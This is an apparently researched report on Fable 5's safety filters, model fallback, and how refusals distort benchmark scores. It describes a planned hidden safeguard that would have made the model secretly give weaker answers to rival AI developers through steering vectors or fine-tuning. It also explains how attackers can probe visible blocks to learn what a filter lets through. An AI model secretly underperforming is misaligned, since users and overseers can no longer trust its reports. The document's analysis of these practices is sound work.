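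The list also records tokens that the total at the top omits. In Anthropic's example, the refused attempt has 535 input tokens and the successful one has 412, but the total shows only 412. That total is correct for the answer but leaves out the cost of a refused attempt that Anthropic charges for.

A fallback block marks the point where one model's output ends and another's begins. Step 5 has none because only Opus runs in a sticky turn. The `model` field shows that Opus answered, but it would show the same thing if the developer had requested Opus. Only the "fallback_message" entry in `usage.iterations` distinguishes the two cases. A program that checks only for fallback blocks would detect the switch in step 3 but miss every sticky turn after it.

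The developer can see from the harness's log that the test file entered the conversation just before the refusal, and can infer that the file triggered the filter, though no record confirms this. If the repair doesn't depend on the file, one solution is to start a new conversation and tell the agent not to open it.

### What changed between June and November

Code written for Fable 5's launch can misread current responses, because Anthropic has since changed both the response format and the billing rules:

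| | June guide | November documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Named categories | cyber, bio, reasoning_extraction | Adds frontier_llm and general_harms |
| Blocks before any output | Free | Charged in three categories |
| Server-side fallback from Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 only | Recommended model for the category, or a list chosen by the developer |
| Fallback block | Names the two models | Also has a `trigger` field with the refusal's category |
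| Switch before a stream begins | No event marks it | A fallback block comes first |
| SDK result if every model refuses | The first refusal | The last refusal |

The `trigger` field is useful because a successful fallback hides the original refusal. In June, a developer using server-side fallback could see that Opus had replaced Fable but not whether the cause was cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic now includes the category in this field, although the value can still be null.

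### How Inspect handles refusals

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's software for running AI evaluations. By default, it records a refusal as "content_filter" and still scores the sample, which is one task in a test, such as a question or a programming problem. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that the sample usually scores zero, the same as if the model had genuinely failed the task.

The `fallback_models` option uses Anthropic's server-side fallback to send refused requests to up to three other models in order. Inspect records which model answered and counts the fallbacks in each sample. It also counts sticky turns, for which the list of switch details is empty. Evaluators can filter for samples in which another model took part. The option doesn't work in batches or when the evaluator reaches Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In those cases Inspect gives a warning and ignores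 the option, so an evaluator who misses the warning may wrongly think fallback is on.

The `fail_on_refusal` option instead turns a refusal into an error that names the model and category. By default, the first error stops the evaluation, so finishing the other samples also requires a setting that tolerates errors. Agents can also retry a refused step before the sample fails. With three retries, for example, the sample fails after the fourth refusal in a row.

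Some evaluations use a second model to grade the answers, and that model may also refuse, for example when asked to read exploit code that the tested model successfully wrote. Setting `fail_on_refusal` for the whole run also applies it to the grader, but evaluators can give the grader a different setting. A sample may still continue after a refusal if the agent's own code runs in the same process as Inspect and catches all errors, including the refusal error.

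Anthropic identifies a conversation by its text within one organisation, so two runs of the same question within an hour might look like one conversation, and sticky routing could then send the second run to Opus without trying Fable first. Anthropic doesn't discuss this case, but an evaluator can check for it by looking for first turns that have a "fallback_message" entry and no entry for Fable.

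Parts of Inspect's documentation appear to be older than Anthropic's current format. UK AISI says that a response from a fallback model doesn't report the category of the original refusal. That was true in June, but Anthropic now documents the `trigger` field, which gives the category. UK AISI also describes the refused attempt as free in one passage, but correctly says in another that Anthropic charges for it in three categories. Because Inspect doesn't use the category, it leaves these charges out of its cost estimates, and a test with a spending limit can exceed it.

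UK AISI also lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5, although Anthropic's apps send blocked biology requests to Opus 5. The apps and the API may follow different rules, or the list may be out of date. Evaluators can check the permitted models through the API before a run. They can also save the original responses to keep the `trigger` field, but a sticky turn doesn't have one, so they have to take its category from the earlier refusal.

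## Have providers run filters that users could not see?

Yes, and in the clearest case, Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that weakened some answers without telling the user. It dropped the safeguard within days, after researchers objected. In February 2026, OpenAI rerouted some coding requests before all of its apps could show a notice. Both companies had mentioned these filters in public documents, and no public evidence shows that either has used an entirely secret filter to alter answers or switch models.

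### Four practices that people call invisible

A provider can hide a filter's work in several ways, which affect the user very differently:

| What the provider does | Documented case | What the user could see |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | Fable 5's first safeguard against AI development, June 2026 | An ordinary-looking answer from Fable 5 |
| Switches the model | GPT-5.3-Codex requests sent to GPT-5.2, February 2026 | The other model's name in the API logs; at first, a notice only in a test version of Codex |
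| Withholds what triggered a known filter | Anthropic's current refusals | The refusal and usually its category, but not the passage or the score |
| Flags a conversation for later review | Anthropic's self-assessment, since June 2026 | The normal answer, with no sign of the flag |

A hidden intervention is a change a provider makes, without telling the user, to how a model answers certain requests. Fable 5's first safeguard fits this description best. The model the user asked for gives an answer that looks complete, so the user has no reason to look for a filter.

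Anthropic's current refusals are a much milder case, because the developer at least knows that a filter acted.

### The safeguard Anthropic announced for Fable 5

Anthropic's launch post of 9 June promised to tell users whenever the filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation moved a request to Opus 4.8. Page 13 of the 319-page system card described another safeguard, which worked differently. It covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic gave three examples:

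- pretraining pipelines, which prepare the huge quantities of text that a model learns from in its first stage of training
- infrastructure for distributed training, which divides the work among many chips
- the design of chips for machine learning.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original version of the passage, which Anthropic soon rewrote. It said the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. Instead, Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. A developer who checked which model had answered would have correctly found that it was Fable 5, but would not have learned that it had been weakened.

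Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 could speed up other companies' work on powerful AI. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original explanation, which referred to a February 2026 risk report. Anthropic feared that other developers would build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, but said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical safeguard would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms.

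### Three ways to weaken an answer

Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 how to split a model's training across 1,000 chips. A provider could weaken the answer by changing Fable 5's input, the calculations it makes while processing that input, or its weights.

Prompt modification changes the text the model reads. For example, the system might add an instruction to keep the answer general, and the engineer would never see it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) had already described a similar technique called "response steering", in which the company can add instructions to Claude's system prompt if a classifier detects that someone may be trying to produce spam or malware. The post doesn't say whether Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic's explicit decision to hide Fable 5's safeguard from the user may have been new. Willison believed it was the first silent intervention the company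 had announced.

A steering vector changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. To make one, engineers can run the model on many detailed answers and many vague ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract the detailed average from the vague one. The result is a list of numbers that points towards vagueness. While the model writes its answer, the system adds some of it at every token:

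new activations = a + s × v

Here a is the original activations, v is the steering vector and s is the steering strength. A small s might make the advice slightly less specific, while a large s could make the text incoherent.

Fine-tuning gives a finished model further training, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small number of weights. For example, one part of a model might have a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all. A common technique leaves that grid unchanged and trains two narrow grids, of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Multiplying these gives a full-sized grid of adjustments to add to the original. The narrow grids contain only 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the original number. A provider could train them to make the model less helpful with AI development, and apply them only to flagged requests.

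Anthropic listed these methods as examples and didn't say which it used. According to the revised system card, Mythos 5 was interviewed about its circumstances and asked for welfare processes around run-time modifications to its "internals", mentioning Fable's modifications specifically. An extra instruction in the prompt wouldn't normally count as a change to a model's internals, so Anthropic probably used steering vectors, fine-tuning or both.

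### How many people it affected

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic (about 300 requests in a million), concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The effect on the organisations concerned could have been much larger. If they made up 0.1% of customers and sent an average number of requests each, about 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. If they sent ten times the average, the share would have been about 3%. Either way, an AI company that relied on Fable 5 could have encountered the safeguard every day, even though most customers never did.

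The estimate also doesn't separate rival labs from people the classifier flagged by mistake. Outsiders couldn't separate them either, because they couldn't tell which answers Anthropic had weakened.

### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models and wrote the Interconnects article, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". "Misaligned" describes AI that acts against what people want from it. The word doesn't quite fit here, because the company chose the behaviour rather than the model, but either way a user can't rely on the answer.

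It isn't clear how bad the answers would have been. Willison described a model that "silently corrupts its replies", which suggests that Fable 5 would introduce mistakes. Anthropic's phrase about limiting effectiveness could also mean that Fable 5 would leave out useful details. A vague plan would usually harm an engineer less than a wrong one, because the engineer could see that something was missing.

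Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back. He expected this to increase the imbalance of power without stopping the advance of AI.

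Howard's objection also applies to a visible filter, which still holds back competitors and benefits Anthropic commercially. Anthropic's safety argument also depends on the claim that it would handle the resulting systems more carefully than the companies it blocks. Critics who doubt this have little reason beyond visibility to prefer the new filter to the hidden one it replaced.

The classifier might also catch some developers by mistake. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov argues that Anthropic's examples describe fairly ordinary programming. A pretraining pipeline includes software that loads data and a plan for dividing it up, and distributed training means coordinating several chips. A company uses the same code patterns to train a frontier system or a small model for its own product, so a classifier that sees one file may be unable to tell how large the finished model will be.

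Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, gave the example of people who develop AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Most such work has little to do with frontier language models, and Anthropic said the safeguard wouldn't affect the vast majority of coding. But a cancer researcher training a large model on medical records could need much of the same training software as a rival lab. According to Understanding AI, academic researchers also worried that they might be unable to benchmark the model properly or use it for AI research in the public interest.

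### How Anthropic reversed the decision

Anthropic announced late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Anthropic's explanation of the safeguard's purpose now included national security. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* reports that the company wanted to keep foreign adversaries from getting ahead of the United States in frontier chips and language models. This explanation is narrower than the one in the original card, which would apply equally to an American developer with weak safeguards.

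Anthropic said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 "starting this week" but did not name a day, so someone who used Fable 5 to plan a training run that week can't be sure which version of the safeguard applied.

Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) on 11 June. According to the changelog, the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model, so it works like Fable 5's other safeguards. In the apps, users see a notice of the switch. On the API, the refusal has its own category, named `frontier_llm` in Anthropic's current documentation. A small company that asks for help with its training software can now see whether the filter has misclassified it as a competitor.

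Lambert asked in his original article why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests. When Anthropic adopted one, he praised the quick change but wrote that it didn't fully restore the lost trust.

### What remains in the revised card

Anthropic's revision makes the original decision harder to reconstruct. In the changelog, Anthropic mentions an "initial version" of the safeguard and lists the edits, but doesn't mention that it had planned to hide the safeguard from users. It also removed the estimate of 0.03% of traffic from the section on new safeguards. Anthropic originally wrote that the safeguard wouldn't affect the vast majority of coding work, and now writes that it shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI development or research. The new promise covers many more of the people who had complained.

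Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the first version of the safeguard. The footnote was in a part of the card about the risk that Claude might, on its own initiative, undermine research at other AI companies. The safeguard was relevant to that risk because it would make Claude secretly do poor work for rival developers, which is the behavior Anthropic was assessing.

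Anthropic kept one account of the old version in section 7.6, which covers model welfare (whether an AI model has experiences or preferences that deserve moral consideration). Anthropic (2026) describes the safeguard there as a runtime modification of Claude's capabilities. Early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, and Mythos 5 showed what the company calls apparent distress. Anthropic then monitored such distress through external signs and probes of the model's activations, and found no increase with the launched version compared with the model without the safeguard.

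Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised concerns, and the company says it had resolved the central ones by the launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement, though it expressed some concerns about that too.

These interviews can't settle whether the model experiences anything. But the prototypes' reasoning failures matter to users because they imply that changing a model's internals can have side effects beyond the intended loss of skill. As described in section 7.6, Anthropic's tests of the final version looked for distress, not for such side effects in the answers.

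### What happened to GPT-5.3-Codex requests

OpenAI described its February 2026 rerouting from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 in its developer documentation, so the filter wasn't secret. But a user who hadn't read the documentation could get answers from the older model without knowing why the answers had become worse.

OpenAI said the people most likely to be rerouted by mistake were developers and security professionals whose work resembled an attack. It also acknowledged that its systems might flag activity unrelated to cybersecurity. It expected the measures to affect a very small portion of traffic, but gave no figure. Nor did it say how many people it rerouted or estimate how many flags were mistakes.

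OpenAI introduced the notices in stages. It promised them for all its clients "in the next few days" when only the test version of Codex's command-line tool had them. The page is undated, so it shows the order of events but not when each client got the notice.

Users especially needed notice because OpenAI's account-level checks could also reroute their later, unrelated requests. The company planned to switch to judging individual requests in most cases. Meanwhile, an affected user could join Trusted Access for Cyber or report a mistake with Codex's `/feedback` command, but neither option helps someone who doesn't know that OpenAI has moved them to another model.

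Unlike Fable 5's hidden safeguard, the switch at least left a record, because the API logs named the model that had answered.

### Flags that don't change the answer

In autumn 2026, Anthropic disclosed its self-assessment system, in which Claude judges a conversation after answering. Business Today reports that the assessment can include the reason for a flag, the category of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused the request. The system covers a large portion of Claude's traffic, on every model released since Fable 5.

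The assessment doesn't block anything by itself, so it isn't a filter in the same sense as the others. Anthropic says it collects no additional data, because it reviews conversations that Claude has already processed. But Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for investigation, and it wrote in a 2025 post on safeguards that patterns of violations can lead to warnings or the loss of an account. In the same post, Anthropic describes an older form of review, in which software summarises a user's individual interactions and then looks for suspicious patterns across the summaries.

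Anthropic's reported false-positive rate of 1% could mean that the system flags 1% of harmless conversations or that 1% of its flags are wrong. Business Today doesn't specify which, and the first would affect far more innocent people. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 conversations are harmful and the system flags 78 of them. Under the first meaning, it would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. It would then be important for a person to check a flag before Anthropic acted against an account.

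Secrecy has a clearer benefit here than in the Fable 5 case. Someone testing ways around the filters can't tell which conversations the system has flagged, and an honest user still gets the full answer. But a harmful answer reaches the user before the system flags it. Anthropic acknowledges that the system can also miss harmful activity, especially when someone tries to avoid detection.

### The case for secrecy

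An attacker can use visible blocks to learn what to change. Suppose a rival lab sends Fable 5 fifty versions of a question about training a model. If the lab can see which versions were blocked, it can keep the others and quickly learn which words and subjects to avoid. It has a harder task if the filter silently weakens some answers instead, because it must work out which ones are worse than they should be. When the advice concerns a training run on 1,000 chips, testing a single answer could take days and cost a lot.

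Secrecy may also allow a narrower filter. If attackers can find out exactly what a filter blocks, the provider has to block some harmless requests as a safety margin. A hidden filter needs a smaller margin, so it affects fewer honest users. Anthropic's warning about more false positives after the change is consistent with this, although the company attributed them to refining its classifiers against new threats.

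However, Anthropic had said publicly that the safeguard existed, so a competing lab would have had good reason to distrust any answer from Fable 5 about training. It could have checked the answer against those of other models or its own engineers. The organisations Anthropic was most worried about were better equipped to do this than a student or a small company.

Anthropic also chose visible blocks for biology and cybersecurity, where an attacker can learn from them in the same way. It considered a biological attack potentially catastrophic, but called the severity of the AI-development risk uncertain. If visible blocks were acceptable for the graver danger, secrecy needed a special justification for AI development. One possible justification is that an attacker would learn more from each block by a narrow AI-development filter than from a block by Fable 5's biology filter, which at launch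 sent almost every biology question to Opus. But that is also an argument for widening the AI-development filter, which would harm honest users less than giving them poor answers they believe to be good.

### The case for notice

mkotlikov argues that users can do something about a mistaken block if they can see it. They may not notice when an answer has been silently weakened. If a visible filter mistakes an engineer for a competitor, the engineer can ask Opus or read a textbook. If the filter is hidden, the engineer might spend a week on a poor training plan and conclude that the idea itself was bad.

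Telling users when a filter acts also helps the provider find its mistakes. A journalist could report Fable 5's block on "What is protein?", for example, because the block was visible. OpenAI relied on such feedback when it asked Codex users to report mistaken rerouting. A hidden filter gets almost no complaints about specific errors, and its provider could easily take that as evidence that the filter works well.

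A hidden filter can also harm users whose requests it never touches. For example, if it weakens the answers to 300 of 30,000 requests about machine learning, users can't tell which 300, so they have reason to doubt all 30,000. If the provider notifies the affected users, the doubt applies only to the 300. Even a filter that blocks ten times as many requests could cause less trouble overall if the provider tells users when it acts.

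Defenders of secrecy can reply that every provider already limits its models without notice, because training leaves a model less capable or less willing in some subjects. But these limits are part of the model and apply to everyone who uses it, so evaluators can measure them and publish the results. A hidden intervention can apply to one customer's request but not to an evaluator's, so published test results may not describe what that customer gets.

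There is a stronger case for telling users about a filter when the provider changes the answer or switches the model, because users act on the result. Providers have more reason to keep a classifier's exact score or the passage that triggered it secret, since these details would help an attacker and honest users can manage without them. Anthropic's current design mostly follows this division.

### Has anyone found an undisclosed filter?

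No one appears to have publicly shown that a provider altered answers or switched models through a filter it had not disclosed anywhere. Anthropic announced Fable 5's safeguard on launch day, and critics learned of it by reading the system card. The original version of the safeguard kept the request on Fable 5. Mint's account could give a different impression, because it reports that researchers "later found out" about the weakening and describes it as an unannounced move to a less capable system.

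Self-assessment comes closest to an undisclosed system because it ran for months before Anthropic's announcement, but it doesn't change answers. Goldman also mentions complaints from earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code in ways that made it worse, but her article doesn't connect them to a safety filter.

Section 7.6 of the card refers to the effects of prototypes of Fable 5's safeguard on "deployed" instances of Mythos 5, which means that Anthropic tried the prototypes on working copies of the model before the launch. The section doesn't say who was using those copies or whether they knew about the prototypes. Anthropic used Mythos 5 extensively internally during that period, so the users may well have been its own staff.

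The lack of a demonstrated case is only weak evidence that no such filter exists. A well-designed hidden filter would produce answers that look like the model's ordinary mistakes, so even a user who suspected one would need many careful comparisons to detect it. The public knows about Fable 5's safeguard because Anthropic chose to write about it.

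## How much do refusals and model switches change benchmark scores?

Refusals and model switches can change a score by anywhere from a fraction of a point to almost 40 points, depending mainly on the subject of the test and whether another model answers the refused tasks. When Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, the model's overall score barely changed, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%.

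### Three ways to score a refused task

Suppose Fable 5 takes a test of 100 tasks. Its filters stop 20 of them, and it solves 64 of the other 80. Opus 4.8 then tries the 20 refused tasks and solves 10. Call the refused share r, Fable's success rate on the tasks it answered alone a, and the fallback model's success rate on the refused tasks b. Here r is 20%, a is 80% and b is 50%. An evaluator can turn these results into three scores:

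| Score | Formula | In the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | (1 − r)a + rb | 74% | How well does the product work with fallback on? |
| Refusal-as-failure | (1 − r)a | 64% | How well does it work for a developer without fallback? |
| Unswitched-only | a | 80% | How well does the model do on the tasks its filters let through? |

Subtracting the refusal-as-failure score from the blended score gives rb, the points the fallback model earned. This is useful because evaluators sometimes publish both scores but not the refused share.

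The unswitched-only score suffers from selection bias because it excludes the tasks that triggered the filter. The 80% score overstates Fable 5's ability if the 20 refused tasks were the hardest in the test, and understates it if they were easy biology questions. Evaluators can make the comparison with other models fairer by scoring every model on the same 80 tasks, but that doesn't show how Fable 5 would have done on the other 20. Only testing a version without filters could show that, and outside evaluators couldn't test Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public.

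### Fable 5 on broad indexes

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its launch with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Fable 5 ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, with a blended score of 64.9. It fell back to Opus on about 8% of tasks. Artificial Analysis separately reported a share of 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office work.

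The company's launch report doesn't include a score that counts refusals as failures, so it's unclear whether Fable 5 would have come first without its fallback to Opus. It led the nearest model from another company, GPT-5.5, by about 5 points. If every task counted equally and Opus solved about 60% of the tasks Fable 5 refused, Opus contributed about 5 points, and losing them would erase that lead. This estimate is rough because the index weights tasks in a more complicated way.

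Fable 5's lead on Humanity's Last Exam looks more secure. It scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 solved the questions Fable 5 refused at its usual rate of roughly 45%, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points. Fable 5 would then have scored about 49% with every refusal counted as a failure, still above Opus 4.8.

Fable 5's score on Vals AI's index was almost the same whether its refusals were counted as failures or passed to another model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback because of many refusals on biology and cybersecurity. With the fallback, Fable 5 came first with 75.15%, about 5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. The deeplearning.ai article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* gives the score as 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. The fallback therefore added only about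 0.2 points, and Fable 5 would have beaten Opus 4.8 under either rule.

ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, published no verified score for Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and ARC Prize didn't want its private questions stored. Anthropic introduced this data policy with the filters, but the filters themselves didn't cause the missing score.

### How many science questions did the filters stop?

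Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, changed more than its overall Vals AI score. It scored 93.18% and ranked second with fallback, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals were counted as failures.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* doesn't give the refused share for this test, but the two scores set limits on it if they come from the same run:

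- Opus earned 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62 points. It can't have solved more questions than it received, so the filters stopped at least 37.6% of them.
- Fable 5 solved 55.56% of all the questions by itself, so it must have answered at least that many. The filters therefore stopped at most 44.4%.

That is between 75 and 88 of the 198 questions. If Fable 5 did as well on the questions it answered as Mythos 5 did on the whole test (94.1%, according to Anthropic), the refused share is 1 − 55.56/94.1, or about 41%, and Opus solved about 92% of the questions it received. This estimate could be wrong because the refused questions may have been harder or easier than the rest, but the number refused has to lie within the range above.

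Replacing Fable 5 with Opus on two fifths of the questions hardly changed the result, because Opus is nearly as good at them. A reader who saw only the blended score would have had no reason to suspect the switch. Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models, and plans to stop reporting it. A blended score is least informative on a test like this, because almost any strong fallback model can answer the questions about as well as the original.

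The low score measures what a developer would have received in June by sending these questions to the API without setting up a fallback. It doesn't show that Fable 5 knows less science than the 93 models ranked above it, but it could be the most relevant number for a company choosing a model for a chemistry course.

### Why long tasks suffer most

A GPQA question normally takes one request, but an agent may make hundreds to finish one task, so even a low block rate can affect many tasks. If each request has an independent probability q of being blocked, the probability of at least one block in n requests is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.1%, a task of 200 requests has an 18% chance of at least one block.

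This also biases the unswitched-only score towards short tasks. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take 20 requests and the other half take 500, and that without interruptions the model would solve 80% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones, or 50% overall. At the same 0.1% chance of a switch per request, about 98% of the short tasks finish without a switch, but only 61% of the long ones do. The unswitched-only score is then 57%, which is 7 points too high even though the switches are unrelated to the tasks' subjects.

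Real blocks depend on the subject and on what the agent finds as it works. LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, tested Fable 5.1 on several biology benchmarks. LatchBio reports in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that on most of them, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these interrupted runs, it had opened an .h5ad file, a format biologists use for measurements of gene activity in individual cells.

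The data may therefore have triggered the filter more often than the question did. If so, an evaluator who sent only the written questions would find fewer refusals than a biologist using the model on real files. The formula above would also be wrong for these tasks, because most of the risk would come when the agent opens the data instead of being spread evenly over the requests.

When a refusal is scored as a failure, a late block wastes more work than an early one, because an agent blocked on its 150th request gets the same zero as one blocked on its first. LatchBio recommends falling back to a second model, which can finish the task without losing that progress. But the result then comes from two models, so it no longer measures what Opus can do by itself.

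Anthropic could compare the same model with and without filters, which outsiders couldn't do. It used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, and ran each task five times. The model scored 88.0% without filters (Mythos 5) and 84.3% with them (Fable 5). In 20.9% of Fable 5's runs, a filter fired and Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% on its own, did the rest of the task.

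Opus scored 5.3 points lower than Mythos 5 overall, so replacing Mythos 5 with Opus on a random 20.9% of runs should lower the score by about 1.1 points. The actual drop was 3.7 points, from 88.0% to 84.3%. Opus may do worse when it takes over a half-finished task, or the filters may trigger most often on the tasks where Mythos 5 has its biggest advantage. The extra drop could also be chance, which can easily shift scores from 445 runs by a couple of points.

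### The Agents' Last Exam figures don't add up

Agents' Last Exam tests agents on long professional tasks with results that a grader can check. Its evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, which switches to Opus automatically, and went through the logs to find the switches. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives these pass rates:

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Fable 5 finished alone | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
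| Those that switched to Opus | 17.6% | Not given | Not given |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% | Not given |

The evaluators appear to have scored the other models on the same unswitched tasks, which is the fairer comparison described above. Fable 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on those tasks, so its lead doesn't come from leaving out tasks that its filters stopped.

The same article says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which doesn't fit the pass rates. If the three Fable 5 figures describe one set of tasks, then:

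22.8(1 − r) + 17.6r = 22.0

This makes the refused share, r, about 15%, or 13% to 17% allowing for rounding. A refused share of 35% would have produced an overall pass rate of 21.0%.

If each model tried each task once and either passed or failed, the rates of 22.8%, 23.8% and 15.8% fit 23, 24 and 16 passes on 101 unswitched tasks. GPT-5.5 would then have passed one more task than Fable 5. The rate of 17.6% could be 9 passes on 51 switched tasks, which would make 152 tasks in all, 34% of them switched, close to the reported 35%. It could also be 3 passes on 17 switched tasks, which would make 118 in all. That would match the reported overall rate of 22.0%, but only 14% of the tasks would be switched, and no whole number of passes on 118 tasks gives GPT-5.5's 24.0%.

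Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, a later page about the benchmark, lists 147 public tasks. That is much closer to 152 than to 118, so 35% is probably about right and the overall pass rates probably come from a different run or set of tasks. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* mentions two leaderboards that could have been mixed up, one that includes tasks needing licensed software or data and one that leaves them out. Neither article shows which figures come from which leaderboard, so the mismatch remains unresolved.

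### Did Fable 5 refuse all of ProgramBench?

In ProgramBench, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. A chart in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* puts Fable 5's fallback rate on this test at 100%, but the article's text doesn't mention the test or identify who ran it. Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, in a summary republished by the site BestHub, says that Fable 5 refused every task, scored zero and still led the ranking.

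Anthropic's system card doesn't report a refusal rate, but it explains why 100% is plausible. The company says it has no separate ProgramBench results for Fable 5 because reconstructing a compiled program belongs to a category of tasks that the cyber filters are meant to block.

Fable 5 can't both score zero and rank first under the same scoring rule. If the filters stopped every task, its score is zero when refusals count as failures, and there is no unswitched-only score because no tasks are left to average. The blended score is Opus 4.8's score, so any first place for Fable 5 would have been earned by Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on 166 of the 200 tasks, leaving out those with unreliable tests, and it passed between 79% and 88% of the hidden checks, depending on how much work it could do. Mythos 5 passed between 84% and 93%.

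### Which version did Anthropic test?

Anthropic had a choice that independent evaluators lacked. It could test Mythos 5 without safeguards, to measure what the underlying model can do, or Fable 5 with them, to measure what the public gets. In the system card it says it chose between them "depending on context" and labelled each result. The choices follow the subject fairly closely:

| Subject | Version tested | Examples |
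|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Mythos 5 | Working exploits for Firefox flaws in 88.4% of attempts |
| Science and expert knowledge | Mythos 5 | GPQA Diamond, 94.1%; Humanity's Last Exam without tools, 59.0% |
| Office work | Mostly Fable 5 | GDPval-AA, 1932 points; OfficeQA Pro, 57.9% |
| Software and computer use | Both, on several tests | SWE-bench Pro, 80.3% and 80%; OSWorld-Verified, 85.0% for each |

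On the benchmarks where Anthropic tested both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two usually scored less than a point apart, with Terminal-Bench as the exception. But the filters are seldom triggered in the subjects those benchmarks cover. Independent evaluators found most of the switches on science tests, for which the card gives a Mythos 5 score but no Fable 5 score.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic says it left Fable 5 out because the filters fired so consistently on all its cyber tests that the model performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to write exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic's comparison with Opus 4.8 refers to the blended score. The chart in its launch post shows Fable 5 making no progress on offensive tasks, but this is the refusal-as-failure score, because the company ran that test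 with fallback off.

The conclusion is reasonable, though Anthropic didn't publish blended cyber scores to support it. On ExploitBench the filters triggered after an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 had some time to work before Opus took over. If Fable 5 had already found a promising approach, Opus might do better than it would starting from scratch.

Using the unfiltered version makes sense for assessing danger, because someone who stole or jailbroke the model would get Mythos 5's abilities. But customers who take these scores for Fable 5's will be misled. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 8.8% of attempts, so a public user should expect a rate near that rather than Mythos 5's 88.4%. The gap is smaller in biology. On the harder part of BioMystery Bench, a test of life science problems, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%.

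The two versions are easy to confuse. Two days after the launch, Anthropic corrected charts in three sections of the card that had "Mythos" where they should have had "Fable". BestHub's summary of the Machine Heart article credits Fable 5 with 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which is Mythos 5's score. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, the card gives 16.9% for Mythos 5 and 13.3% for Fable 5, but Mythos 5 took the public tasks and Fable 5 took a separate private set, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the filters.

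Anthropic's test of unnecessary refusals can mislead in a similar way. Fable 5 declined only 0.01% of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects that Anthropic sent it through the API, while a filter stopped about two fifths of the questions in GPQA Diamond. One reason for the difference is that the requests covered subjects in Anthropic's usage policy, not graduate-level science. Another is that Anthropic ran the test with model switching on. An answer from Opus would presumably not count as a refusal, so the test could miss most of the interruptions that users complained about.

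### Fable 5 after its return

Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, ran Fable 5 twice on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In June the model led by 20 points, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). After Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with an additional cyber classifier, the model scored 54.8% and led Opus 4.8 by 9.5 points.

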